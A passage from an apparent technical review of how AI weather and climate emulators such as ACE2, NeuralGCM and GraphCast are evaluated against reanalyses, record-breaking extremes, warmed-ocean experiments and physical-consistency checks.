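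A single statistic could easily have given the wrong ranking. Pallotta and colleagues mapped how strongly rainfall varies on a yearly timescale and compared the contrasts between regions with those in the GPCP observations. NeuralGCM-precip seemed the most realistic, with contrasts 1.17 times as strong as observed, against 1.56 for ACE2. But its map had a correlation of only 0.24 with the observed map, compared with 0.84 for ACE2, which means that its contrasts, though about the right strength, were largely in the wrong places.

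The models' ranking also depended on which process was measured. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a vast area of tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards and recurs every 30 to 60 days. PMP measures it by dividing the strength of eastward-moving rainfall waves by that of westward-moving ones. From November to April the observed ratio is 2.49. NeuralGCM-evap had a ratio of about 2.5, even though its map of average rainfall was poor. ACE2's ratio was 2.05 and NeuralGCM-precip's was 3.52. Only some of the CMIP6 models came close to the observed value.

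PMP evaluates monsoons by tracking the fraction of the year's rain that has fallen by each date. ACE2 followed the observed timing in most of the six regions tested, but NeuralGCM-precip's monsoon began too early in five of the six. Both rainfall versions of NeuralGCM also missed much of the monsoon over India.

Some runs did not last long enough for a full evaluation. ACE2 completed ten runs, as did the original NeuralGCM with a correction that holds global air pressure steady. Only three NeuralGCM-evap runs remained stable to the end of 2014, and no NeuralGCM-precip run did. The rainfall results for these two versions therefore come from fewer or shorter simulations.

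Pallotta and colleagues also found that processing the model's output could create apparent errors. ACE2 stores the atmosphere in layers that follow the terrain, so they had to interpolate its output to standard pressure levels. At the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 kilometres up, the score depended on how they interpolated. They reduced the problem by leaving out places where that level would be underground.

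### Whether AI models beat physics-based models

The claim that AI models simulate the recent climate better than physics-based models rests mainly on their lower RMSB. But that score measures distance from ERA5, and ERA5 has errors of its own. If *m* is a model's true error at some place and *e* is ERA5's, then:

mean of (*m* − *e*)² = mean of *m*² + mean of *e*² − 2 × mean of (*m* × *e*)

For a physics-based model whose errors are unrelated to ERA5's, the last term is about zero, so ERA5's errors make the model look worse than it is. An AI model learns some of ERA5's errors, so the last term makes it look better.

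For example, suppose ERA5 has a typical error of 0.5 K, and a physics-based model and an AI model both have a true error of 1 K. Against ERA5, the physics-based model scores √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12 K. If the AI model has copied all of ERA5's error and the rest of its error is unrelated, it scores √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 K. The AI model looks 23% better, although the two are equally accurate.

This advantage is small where ERA5 is accurate, as it is for temperature and wind in well-observed regions. Some of the AI models' lead there is probably real, but GFDL-CM4 is only one physics-based model. Pallotta and colleagues found that ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM often simulated temperature and wind about as well as the wider CMIP6 group, and sometimes better.

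Rainfall provides better evidence for ACE2. The model learned rainfall from ERA5, but Pallotta and colleagues scored it against GPCP, so copying ERA5's errors would not have improved its score. For March to May, its rainfall was unusually close to the observations by the standards of CMIP6 models. However, ACE2 had trained on most of the test years, and the two rainfall versions of NeuralGCM did much worse.

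The claim is weakest for trends. On average, physics-based models with all forcings came close to the observed land warming, while the AIMIP models ranged from slight cooling to roughly the right amount. Even the good matches are hard to interpret, because physics-based models that received only the ocean's history warmed by 0.60 K. An AI model that warms by 0.96 K with similar inputs may have learned to attribute the effects of greenhouse gases to the ocean.

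The best AI models appear to be more accurate than physics-based models high above the tropics. Observations other than ERA5 also show that physics-based models warm too fast there, so this result does not depend only on the data the AI models learned from.

### Errors in the reference data

The reference record for tropical humidity is in doubt. In ERA5, the air about 1.5 kilometres above the tropical oceans dried after 1981, then regained a similar amount of moisture from the late 1990s. In physics-based models, it moistened steadily. Baxter and colleagues found that the AI models matched neither pattern closely. The air became slightly moister in NeuralGCM, the ArchesWeather runs ranged from slight moistening to close to ERA5's trend, and humidity changed little in the other models that output it.

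The physics-based models do badly on this test when scored against ERA5. But two other reanalyses, Japan's JRA-3Q and NASA's MERRA-2, do not match ERA5's drying. Allan, Willett and colleagues (2022), in *Global changes in water vapor 1979‐2020*, consider the drying before about 1993 suspect, because microwave satellites show that total water vapour has increased since 1979. They found that global water vapour rose by about 1% per decade from 1988 to 2014, both in observations and in physics-based simulations with prescribed oceans. An AI model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would get the best score even though it had probably copied a false trend.

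Reanalyses also disagree over longer periods. *Global total precipitable water variations and trends during 1958-2021* (2022) reports that water vapour over the tropics increased by 0.61% per decade in ERA5 and by 0.97% in JRA-55, an older Japanese reanalysis. Rainfall trends differ between datasets too. Most AI models failed to reproduce ERA5's trend towards heavier rain near the equator in the central Pacific, but Henn and colleagues note that ERA5's rainfall trends do not fully match those in GPCP.

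ECMWF is now producing ERA6, a replacement for ERA5. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues) says it will cover more than 75 years. *The ERA6 Reanalysis* (Bell, Hersbach and colleagues, 2025) lists the stratosphere, temperature near the ground and tropical cyclones among its improvements. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) acknowledges that an AI model is only as good as its training data. Scoring existing AI models against ERA6 would show how much their results depend on the reanalysis they learned from. But ERA6 comes from the same centre as ERA5 and uses many of the same observations, so it may share some of ERA5's errors.

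Observations that did not pass through ECMWF's model would be a more independent test. Comparison with GPCP can show whether a model's rain is realistic or merely resembles ERA5's, and comparison with microwave measurements can do the same for water vapour. These records have faults too. Allan and colleagues found that ground-based measurements share ERA5's suspect early drying, and that one satellite instrument, AIRS, does not show the increase in water vapour since 2002 that appears in other satellite records, ERA5 and the models. An evaluator can guard against such faults by scoring every model against several datasets and checking whether the ranking changes.

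## Testing models on conditions they have never seen

The scores described so far mostly show how well a model reproduces weather and climate similar to its training data. But accurate warnings matter most when the weather is extreme, and climate projections are about conditions that have not occurred yet. An out-of-distribution test checks a model on conditions outside the range of its training data. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* asks for two abilities that such tests can measure: forecasting rare and possibly unprecedented weather, and simulating a physically consistent response to forcing that nobody has observed. Evaluators can use four designs:

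| Design | Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select record-breaking events | Score forecasts of weather more extreme than anything at that place in the training years | Skill on many real events | The selection can favour models that exaggerate extremes |
| Remove a class of events from training | Train versions of a model with and without the events, then test them on new ones | Whether missing examples cause the errors | Evaluators have to retrain the model |
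| Warm the ocean artificially | Raise the prescribed sea surface temperature, usually by 2 or 4 K | How a model responds to a warmer world | No observations exist for comparison |
| Treat a physics-based model as reality | Train on its present climate and test on its future climate | Whether a training method can extrapolate, with the right answer known | The right answer is itself only a simulation |

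### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran the first global test of the first kind. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in the test year counted as a record. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for a single grid cell at a single time, so one large heatwave can produce thousands. Even so, heat records made up less than 0.1% of all cases in 2020, too few to have much effect on an overall score.

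The researchers compared GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Fudan University's FuXi and operational versions of the first two with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all the cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower errors than HRES at most lead times for both temperature and wind. Pangu-Weather did so only for wind.

The ranking reversed on the records alone. HRES was more accurate than the AI models for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and smaller after five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

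The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the intensity of those that occurred, and they often erred on the same events. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

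### The forecaster's dilemma

Someone who predicts a disaster every day will look accurate if people check the forecasts only on days when disasters happen. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. If evaluators choose cases by their outcome, a forecaster can improve the score by exaggerating. Zhang and colleagues chose their cases this way when they calculated errors on record-breaking events.

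The same selection penalises smooth forecasts. Suppose a sharp forecast varies as much as the real weather and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Multiplying all its anomalies by 0.9 gives a smoother forecast with the lowest possible squared error. If the weather follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the two forecasts have these errors:

| Forecast | RMSE on all days | RMSE on days 3 standard deviations above average |
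|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Smoothed | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The smoothed forecast wins overall and loses clearly on the extreme days, although both contain exactly the same information. For an outcome *y* and a correlation *r*, the average errors are:

sharp forecast: −(1 − *r*) × *y*

smoothed forecast: −(1 − *r*²) × *y*

With a correlation of 0.9, the smoothed forecast underestimates the anomaly by 19% on average, and the sharp one by 10%. The underestimate grows linearly as the outcome becomes more extreme, even though neither forecast has a cap. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the growing errors found by Zhang and colleagues do not establish that the models fail to extrapolate. All three basic AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study give a single, smoothed forecast.

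Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Besides reporting errors over all cases, they calculated precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. A model whose forecasts are too extreme gets high recall but low precision. They also raised and lowered each model's forecasts by multiples of their usual variability, so that a model whose forecasts were too mild could predict more records. HRES still had higher precision for the same recall. HRES was also more accurate than operational GraphCast when they compared the two only in cases where both had predicted a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome.

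These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better only because its forecasts were too extreme. They do not show that the AI models did worse because the events were new to them. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. That version still did worse than HRES on the 2020 records, a result more consistent with smoothing than with a lack of examples.

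The results also depend on the reference data. When Zhang and colleagues identified records with ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5, the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235, possibly because the analyses come from a finer grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of the models.

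### Newer models

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi date from 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues expected newer, probabilistic models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Two groups published tests of this in October 2026, and the expectation was wrong for heat.

Both groups avoided the forecaster's dilemma by scoring every case, including those where no record occurred. One of their scores, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The other is a version of the CRPS that ignores differences below the old record. If the record is 40°C and four ensemble members predict 37, 39, 41 and 43°C, the evaluator raises the first two to 40°C. The evaluator does the same to the observed temperature if it was below 40°C, then calculates the CRPS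 as usual. A member that predicts a record on an ordinary day still makes the score worse, so exaggerating does not help.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECMWF ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its scores for extremes remained worse than the AI models'. Weather-station measurements confirmed the results.

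Wessel and colleagues defined a record as a value above the maximum for 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Some of the records may therefore have been within its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues moved the baseline to 1979–2021 and tested four AI models: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. They also measured how far each event went beyond the old record:

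depth = (new value − old record) / standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes

For example, if a town's highest July temperature has a standard deviation of 2 K from year to year, a temperature 3 K above the old record has a depth of 1.5.

The AI models beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every depth and lead time from two to ten days, when measured against ERA5. Their advantage on heat records grew with depth, but it should have shrunk if their forecasts were capped near the training maximum. Their advantage on wind records shrank as the records became deeper and the forecasts longer.

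Van Velthoven and colleagues add that some of the AI models' improvement came mainly from cases where no record occurred, so a better score can reflect fewer false alarms as well as better warnings. The two groups also found different faults in the ECMWF ensemble. At a lead time of three days, Wessel and colleagues counted 48% more heat records than it had predicted, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the deepest ones. The groups used different references and baselines, which may explain the difference. Both tested only 2022, so the heat result needs repeating in other years.

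Tropical cyclones remain a weakness for AI weather models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 with enough data to compare, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds early in the forecast. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and the AI models' storms resembled ERA5's even after the models were fine-tuned on ECMWF's stronger analyses. The models may therefore have learned to underestimate winds partly from ERA5.

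*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models generally remain better for record-breaking events. The review left out preprints, and it notes that nearly all the studies of records used single-forecast models trained on squared error. Its conclusion is still reasonable for those older models, but for heat records, the October studies favour probabilistic AI models.

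### Removing strong cyclones from training

A test on records cannot control which similar events a model has already seen, but evaluators can control this by removing a class of events from the training data. In 2019 Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori tried this with a simple chaotic system of three equations. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on its full range of behaviour, but did very badly in any part of that range that they had left out of the training data.

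*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real weather. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version's training data included every sample. Another's excluded all samples containing a cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point hurricane scale. A third excluded these storms only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

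All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so training on weaker storms was not enough. The global scores alone would not have revealed this problem.

Removing storms from the training data for just one ocean hurt the forecasts less. Sun and colleagues report that FourCastNet showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. It applies the same network to the whole globe, so it may not need an example from the Atlantic if its training data include similar storms in the Pacific.

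The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 brought about twice as much rain as the highest amount in the region's training data. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS still predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the AI models' success to dynamically similar storms elsewhere in the training data. The paper calls this translocation, as distinct from extrapolation, in which a model predicts something stronger than it has seen anywhere.

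The distinction affects how to interpret the studies of records, which define a record separately for each place. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can sometimes forecast it without extrapolating far. This isn't possible when the hottest places on Earth become hotter still, because the model has no examples from anywhere else that hot.

AI models had mixed results on other unprecedented events. In July 2021, rain in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but underestimated the total by more. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than operational physics-based models did, but they failed to reproduce the sharp change in temperature.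 Researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, they timed this front well because it moved at a typical speed despite its unusual intensity.

StormGen, a generator of artificial storms described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), has also produced events beyond its training range. Its developers removed 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall from its training data, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each removed storm and told it to generate an extreme storm, repeating this 32 times per storm. Many of the results fell within the removed range. This is useful for estimating flood risk, but it is easier than forecasting because the developers told the model that the storm would be extreme.

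### Warming the ocean

There are no observations of a climate that has not occurred, so climate scientists simulate one by raising the sea surface temperature everywhere by the same amount. Physics-based modellers have long used this experiment because it is simple and the atmosphere adjusts quickly. AIMIP's organisers asked for simulations with increases of 2 and 4 K.

Physics-based models consistently predict more warming over land than over the ocean. Winds spread heat high in the atmosphere, so the air there warms by similar amounts over land and sea. Moisture causes the difference near the ground. As moist air over the ocean warms, its temperature falls less steeply with height, so the surface warms less than the air above. Dry air over land does not change in this way, so the ground has to warm more to match the warming above it.

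Henn and colleagues found that the AI models disagreed far more in this experiment than in simulations of recent decades. The groups had also filled in the missing ocean temperatures over land in different ways:

| Model | Ocean input over land | Was that input warmed too? | Land response |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Replaced by learned land and ice values | No | Warms more than the ocean |
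| DLESyM | Interpolated between oceans | Yes | Warms more than the ocean |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Long-term average | No | Warms, but without the extra land warming |
| cBottle | 290 K everywhere | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Long-term average | No | Cools |
| ACE2.1 | Replaced by the model's own land temperature | No | Cools |

The three models that cooled the land also warmed the air over the ocean too little. Rainfall responses also varied widely, but most models produced heavier rain along the main tropical rain belts, as GFDL-CM4 does.

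The values filled in over land may distort the test. When the organisers warm the ocean by 4 K, cBottle still receives 290 K over the continents, so the temperature contrast in its input changes artificially at every coast. In the training data, a relatively cool continent might coincide with cold weather on land. DLESyM has the opposite problem because its developers also warmed the values over land, so some of its land warming may come directly from the input.

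The treatment of values over land cannot fully explain the results. The ArchesWeather models, cBottle and MD-1.5 all received constant values over land, but only cBottle and MD-1.5 cooled. ACE2.1 and NeuralGCM-HRD both avoided artificial filling and gave opposite results. Henn and colleagues suspect that the networks' designs and their sensitivity to large-scale changes in the input also matter. Running the same trained model with different values over land could show how much those values affect the result.

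Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming*, tested earlier versions of ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM. They ran each model for ten years with average ocean temperatures and for another ten with the ocean 2 K warmer. NeuralGCM again produced the extra land warming. cBottle produced too little, and ACE2 warmed some land areas and cooled others. Unlike AIMIP's version, this ACE2 takes carbon dioxide as an input, which Zhang and Merlis held constant. Its land response was still wrong, so AIMIP's rule against carbon dioxide inputs cannot be the only cause of the error.

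All three AI models increased global rainfall by roughly 3% per kelvin, about as much as the physics-based model. Extreme rain in the tropics increased by 3.1–4.5% per kelvin in the AI models, compared with 4.6% in the physics-based one. Zhang and Merlis think the models could learn this from the present climate, because warmer air already holds more water and moister air already produces more rain. But the agreement on average rainfall came partly from errors that cancelled out. In the AI models, heavy rain began with too little extra moisture, but then increased too little in the moistest air.

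cBottle made a more serious error in its energy balance. A stable climate loses more energy to space as it warms. When Zhang and Merlis warmed the whole ocean, cBottle reflected so much less sunlight that the planet gained energy overall. If the ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. When they warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle's response was stable. Patches of warm water resemble El Niño, which cBottle had seen in training, whereas the whole ocean had never been 2 K warmer. Passing the patch test therefore says little about how a model will handle global warming.

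NeuralGCM did best overall, but it was unstable with the warmed version of the ocean data that Zhang and Merlis used for ACE2. They had to use a different average of ocean temperatures and run the model on Google's own processors, because it drifted and eventually failed on NVIDIA's. The comparison therefore shows how NeuralGCM responds when it remains stable, but doesn't establish that it is reliably stable.

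### Why physics-based models are the yardstick

No one has observed a world whose ocean is 4 K warmer everywhere. Real warming is uneven, so future observations will not match the experiment exactly either. Evaluators can therefore only compare an AI model with physics-based models and the theory behind them.

The two studies of a warmer ocean are less independent than they seem, because Zhang and Merlis used AM4, which is also the atmospheric part of GFDL-CM4, AIMIP's comparison model. If AM4 responds wrongly in some respect, both studies will have the same error.

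A disagreement with AM4 matters more for some quantities than for others. Physics-based models agree on the extra land warming, and scientists understand its cause, so an AI model that cools the land is almost certainly wrong. But physics-based models disagree about how clouds will change the amount of sunlight reflected to space, so an AI model that differs from AM4 on this could be wrong or could be closer to the truth. Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by comparing AI models with the full range of physics-based results and counting a result as a fault only if it falls outside that range or contradicts well-established theory.

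### Testing on a simulated future

In the fourth design, an evaluator trains a network only on a physics-based model's simulation of the present, then gives it the forcing for a warmer climate and compares its output with the physics-based model's simulation of that climate. The right answer is available for every place and quantity, and errors in ERA5 cannot affect the result because both simulations come from the same model. If the network fails, there is little reason to expect the same method to work when trained on ERA5. Passing the test shows that the method can extrapolate in a simulated world, where the physics may be simpler than in the real one.

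Some existing experiments come close to this design. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) studied the storm that damaged California's Oroville Dam in 2017. It used a physics-based model to simulate the storm in a warmer future and a cooler past, and treated the results as the truth. The AI models it tested had learned from historical weather, not from the physics-based model. In the future case, two of them, AFNO and SFNO, lost almost all of the climate-change signal within 24 hours, which suggests that they returned the atmosphere to a state like those in their training data.

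The developers of ACE2 trained another version on physics-based simulations of several climates. Zhang and Merlis report that this version does warm the land more than the ocean. It also cools the stratosphere when carbon dioxide rises, as physics-based models do. ACE2's type of network can therefore represent these responses, and the version trained on ERA5 probably lacks them because recent history contains too little information about them. However, the new version's training data already included other climates, so these results are not evidence that it can extrapolate. It learned the physics-based model's response to warming, including any mistakes.

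## Checking whether a model is right for physical reasons

ACE2 reproduces the warming of recent decades but responds wrongly when only the ocean warms. A score against the historical record can't reveal this fault, because a model can match the record for the wrong reasons. Evaluators look for such faults by changing one input at a time and checking whether physically linked quantities, such as temperature and wind, change together.

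### Causes that rose together

Suppose that over several decades the ocean warms by 0.4 K, carbon dioxide rises by 50 parts per million (ppm) and the land warms by 0.9 K. The warmer ocean causes 0.6 K of the land warming, and the gas causes the other 0.3 K directly. Three rules reproduce this history exactly:

| Rule | Land warming | In the past | If the ocean warms 4 K and carbon dioxide stays constant |
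|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 × ocean warming + 0.006 × ppm | 0.9 K | 6 K |
| Ocean only | 2.25 × ocean warming | 0.9 K | 9 K |
| Gas only | 0.018 × ppm | 0.9 K | 0 K |

A model that never receives carbon dioxide would learn the ocean-only rule. Statisticians call its error omitted-variable bias, because the model attributes the effect of a missing cause to one that rose alongside it:

learned ocean effect = true ocean effect + direct gas effect × (rise in gas / ocean warming)

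In the example, this is 1.5 + 0.006 × 125 = 2.25. A model that receives both inputs could learn any of the three rules, or a mixture of them. El Niño helps a little to separate the causes, since it warms and cools the ocean while carbon dioxide keeps rising, but it does so in only part of the ocean.

AIMIP doesn't allow its models to use carbon dioxide as an input, which exposes them to omitted-variable bias. But a model that does use it, like the original ACE2, can attribute the ocean's effect to carbon dioxide.

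### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

Baxter and colleagues measured how much the original ACE2 relies on each input by repeating their 37 runs with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. The ocean still warmed as observed. For comparison, they used physics-based simulations with all forcings and others in which only the ocean and sea ice changed. The table shows how much of each trend from 1981 to 2014 remained:

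| Trend | Physics-based models | ACE2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over land | 67% (0.60 K of 0.90 K) | None |
| Warming about 10 kilometres above the tropics | Most | Almost none |
| Poleward shift of the southern summer jet stream | 75% | Largely lost |
| Match with the observed summer wind pattern over Europe | 31% | 31% |
| Strength of the waves in that pattern | 69% | 68% |

ACE2 therefore warms the land mainly because carbon dioxide rises, whereas in physics-based models most of the land warming comes through the ocean. The physics-based runs also hold ozone, airborne particles and other influences constant, but that difference is unlikely to explain why ACE2 lost all of its land warming.

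ACE2 divides the trend in summer winds over Europe between the two causes almost exactly as physics-based models do, although all the models underestimate the trend. Evaluators therefore need to repeat this test for each quantity they care about.

The fixed runs also change how to interpret an earlier comparison. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared regional trends in ACE2, NeuralGCM and physics-based models with those in ERA5. Both AI models reproduced the Arctic's unusually fast warming, probably helped by the prescribed ocean and sea ice. Outside the tropics, ACE2 best reproduced how warming varies with height. This surprised the researchers because NeuralGCM, unlike ACE2, has a physics-based solver. They suggested that ACE2 might have benefited from its carbon dioxide input.

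The later runs make that explanation more plausible, because ACE2 loses its warming over land and high above the tropics when carbon dioxide stays constant. ACE2's better match is therefore weak evidence that it simulates how heat moves better than NeuralGCM does.

Rucker and colleagues also found trends that neither AI model reproduced, including the increase in extreme heat and the drying of the air over the US Southwest. ACE2 did reproduce the drying of southern South America, which NeuralGCM and the physics-based models missed. The researchers suspect that the AI models would do better near the ground if they included soil moisture. Baxter and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the study and say its analysis of temperature and land humidity agrees with their own finding about carbon dioxide.

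### Training on causes that vary separately

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, tried to correct the fault by changing the training data. They used output from SHiELD, because a physics-based model can simulate combinations of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide that have never occurred. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. The ocean warmed by 1 K a year in every run, while the carbon dioxide concentration changed at random every 30 days:

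concentration = 2<sup>*n*</sup> × central value, with *n* between −2 and 2

The central value was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration, so the full range ran from a quarter to 16 times that concentration. A network can't learn the gas-only rule from these runs, because carbon dioxide jumps up and down while the land warms steadily with the ocean.

Clark and colleagues trained a new version of ACE2 on 30 years each of these simulations, historical simulations, and simulations of climates that had settled at a constant level of carbon dioxide. As a control, they trained the same network on 90 years of data without the random runs. Both training sets were the same size, so any consistent difference between the two models must come from what the data contained.

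With carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level, the older version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, while the new model closely followed SHiELD. When the researchers warmed the ocean by 4 K, the land cooled in the older version, but the new model reproduced SHiELD's temperature response with an RMSE of 0.22 K. The control did reasonably well with fixed carbon dioxide but much worse in the more extreme tests, so the mildest test alone would not have revealed its weakness.

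In the hardest test, carbon dioxide quadruples suddenly and a simple ocean warms in response. The ocean takes years to adjust, which slows the warming of the air above it. Another earlier version of ACE2 was trained only on settled climates, where quadrupled carbon dioxide always came with an ocean that had already warmed, so it shifted almost at once towards the final climate. Its lower atmosphere adjusted in about 90 days. Its stratosphere adjusted in less than 15 days, compared with about 60 in SHiELD. The new model matched SHiELD's timing.

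Developers can't use this remedy for a model trained only on ERA5, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with random carbon dioxide levels. The new model also inherits SHiELD's errors. In one of the new model's four 1,000-year runs, the climate changed abruptly in year 506, and the air near the ground warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. Clark and colleagues have not explained the change, but their control experiments suggest that the runs with random carbon dioxide are not the main cause.

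### Whether linked quantities change together

Evaluators need a copy of the trained model to experiment with its inputs, but they can run other checks on published output. Baxter and colleagues call a model physically consistent if its temperature, humidity and winds respond together to forcing as established theory and physics-based experiments predict.

Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, because it helps the thin air there radiate heat to space. Ozone loss has also cooled the stratosphere, because ozone absorbs sunlight. AIMIP models receive neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input, and nothing in their inputs should cause this cooling, yet most of them reproduce it. They have probably learned to associate it with ocean warming over the same period. If so, they would miss the effect of a recovering ozone layer.

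ACE2.1 has almost no temperature trend in the stratosphere. This makes it look worse when compared with ERA5, but it is more consistent with the inputs the model receives. The evidence is limited because only two of AIMIP's seven standard heights represent the stratosphere, and some developers did not train their models on the whole stratosphere.

The southern jet stream, a band of strong westerly winds, provides another check. It has moved towards the pole in summer, and theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and Antarctica about 10 kilometres up. In ERA5, the contrast grew by 0.84 K between 1981 and 2014. ACE2.1 and ArchesWeatherGen reproduced the shift without an increase in the contrast, so they probably did so for the wrong physical reason.

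Most of the other AI models behaved as the theory predicts. AI runs with a larger increase in the contrast tended to have a larger shift, with a correlation of 0.68 across all runs. The correlation fell to 0.49 when Baxter and colleagues left out the models that did not warm globally, which was still higher than the 0.39 in physics-based models.

A consistent model can still be inaccurate. In physics-based models, the temperature contrast increased by 1.55 K, almost twice the increase in ERA5, mainly because the models cooled the air near Antarctica too much. Evaluators therefore need to check both the relationship between the changes and the size of each one.

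### Conservation laws and impossible values

Some checks need no reference data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues plan to test whether WP-MIP forecasts describe states that the atmosphere could be in, an approach they call falsification. Negative rainfall, which has appeared in some AI forecasts, is an obvious failure. A program can count such values, but developers can remove them automatically, as ACE2's developers do, so their absence is weak evidence that the rest of the forecast is realistic.

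Energy is harder to check, because even physics-based models don't account for all of it. SHiELD's atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre that its recorded energy flows do not explain. Clark and colleagues therefore made their model match SHiELD's budget, including this unexplained heating. After every six-hour step, they add the same small correction to the temperature everywhere:

correction = (energy received − increase in stored energy) / effective heat capacity of the atmosphere

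The correction balances the global energy budget but doesn't show whether the energy flows are right or where the error arose. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the correction improved the model trained without random runs but did not fix its timing. The model trained with random runs roughly conserved energy even without the correction.

A constraint can also turn one error into another. In the same test, the version of ACE2 trained on settled climates added moisture to the air far too quickly. To balance the moisture budget, its correction cut global rainfall by almost 1 millimetre a day, about ten times the decrease in SHiELD.

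Conservation laws can help a network in a warmer climate. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Tom Beucler and colleagues with three networks that represented the effects of convection, the rising and sinking of air in clouds. One had no constraints, another was penalised in training for breaking conservation laws, and a third had the laws built into its structure. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but both of the others beat it in a climate 4 K warmer. The unconstrained network's typical violation of the conservation laws also grew with the warming, from roughly 20 to 550 watts per square metre. An evaluator could have detected the smaller violation in the training climate, before testing the network in a warmer one.

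### The growth of tiny errors

Forecasters can never measure the atmosphere perfectly, so how far ahead they can forecast depends on how fast small errors grow. If errors doubled every two days, whatever their size, making the starting error 1,000 times smaller would extend a useful forecast by about 20 days. Each further reduction of that size would add another 20 days, in principle without limit.

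The real atmosphere is thought to behave differently because very small errors grow fastest. They spread from small, fast motions to larger ones, so each improvement in the starting data extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the starting state and measured how quickly the resulting winds diverged. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI models trained on ERA5 or on physics-based simulations were still chaotic, but small differences grew at the same rate as large ones. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier found the same in GenCast and NeuralGCM, so neither a probabilistic design nor a physics-based solver is enough to restore the especially fast growth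 of very small errors.

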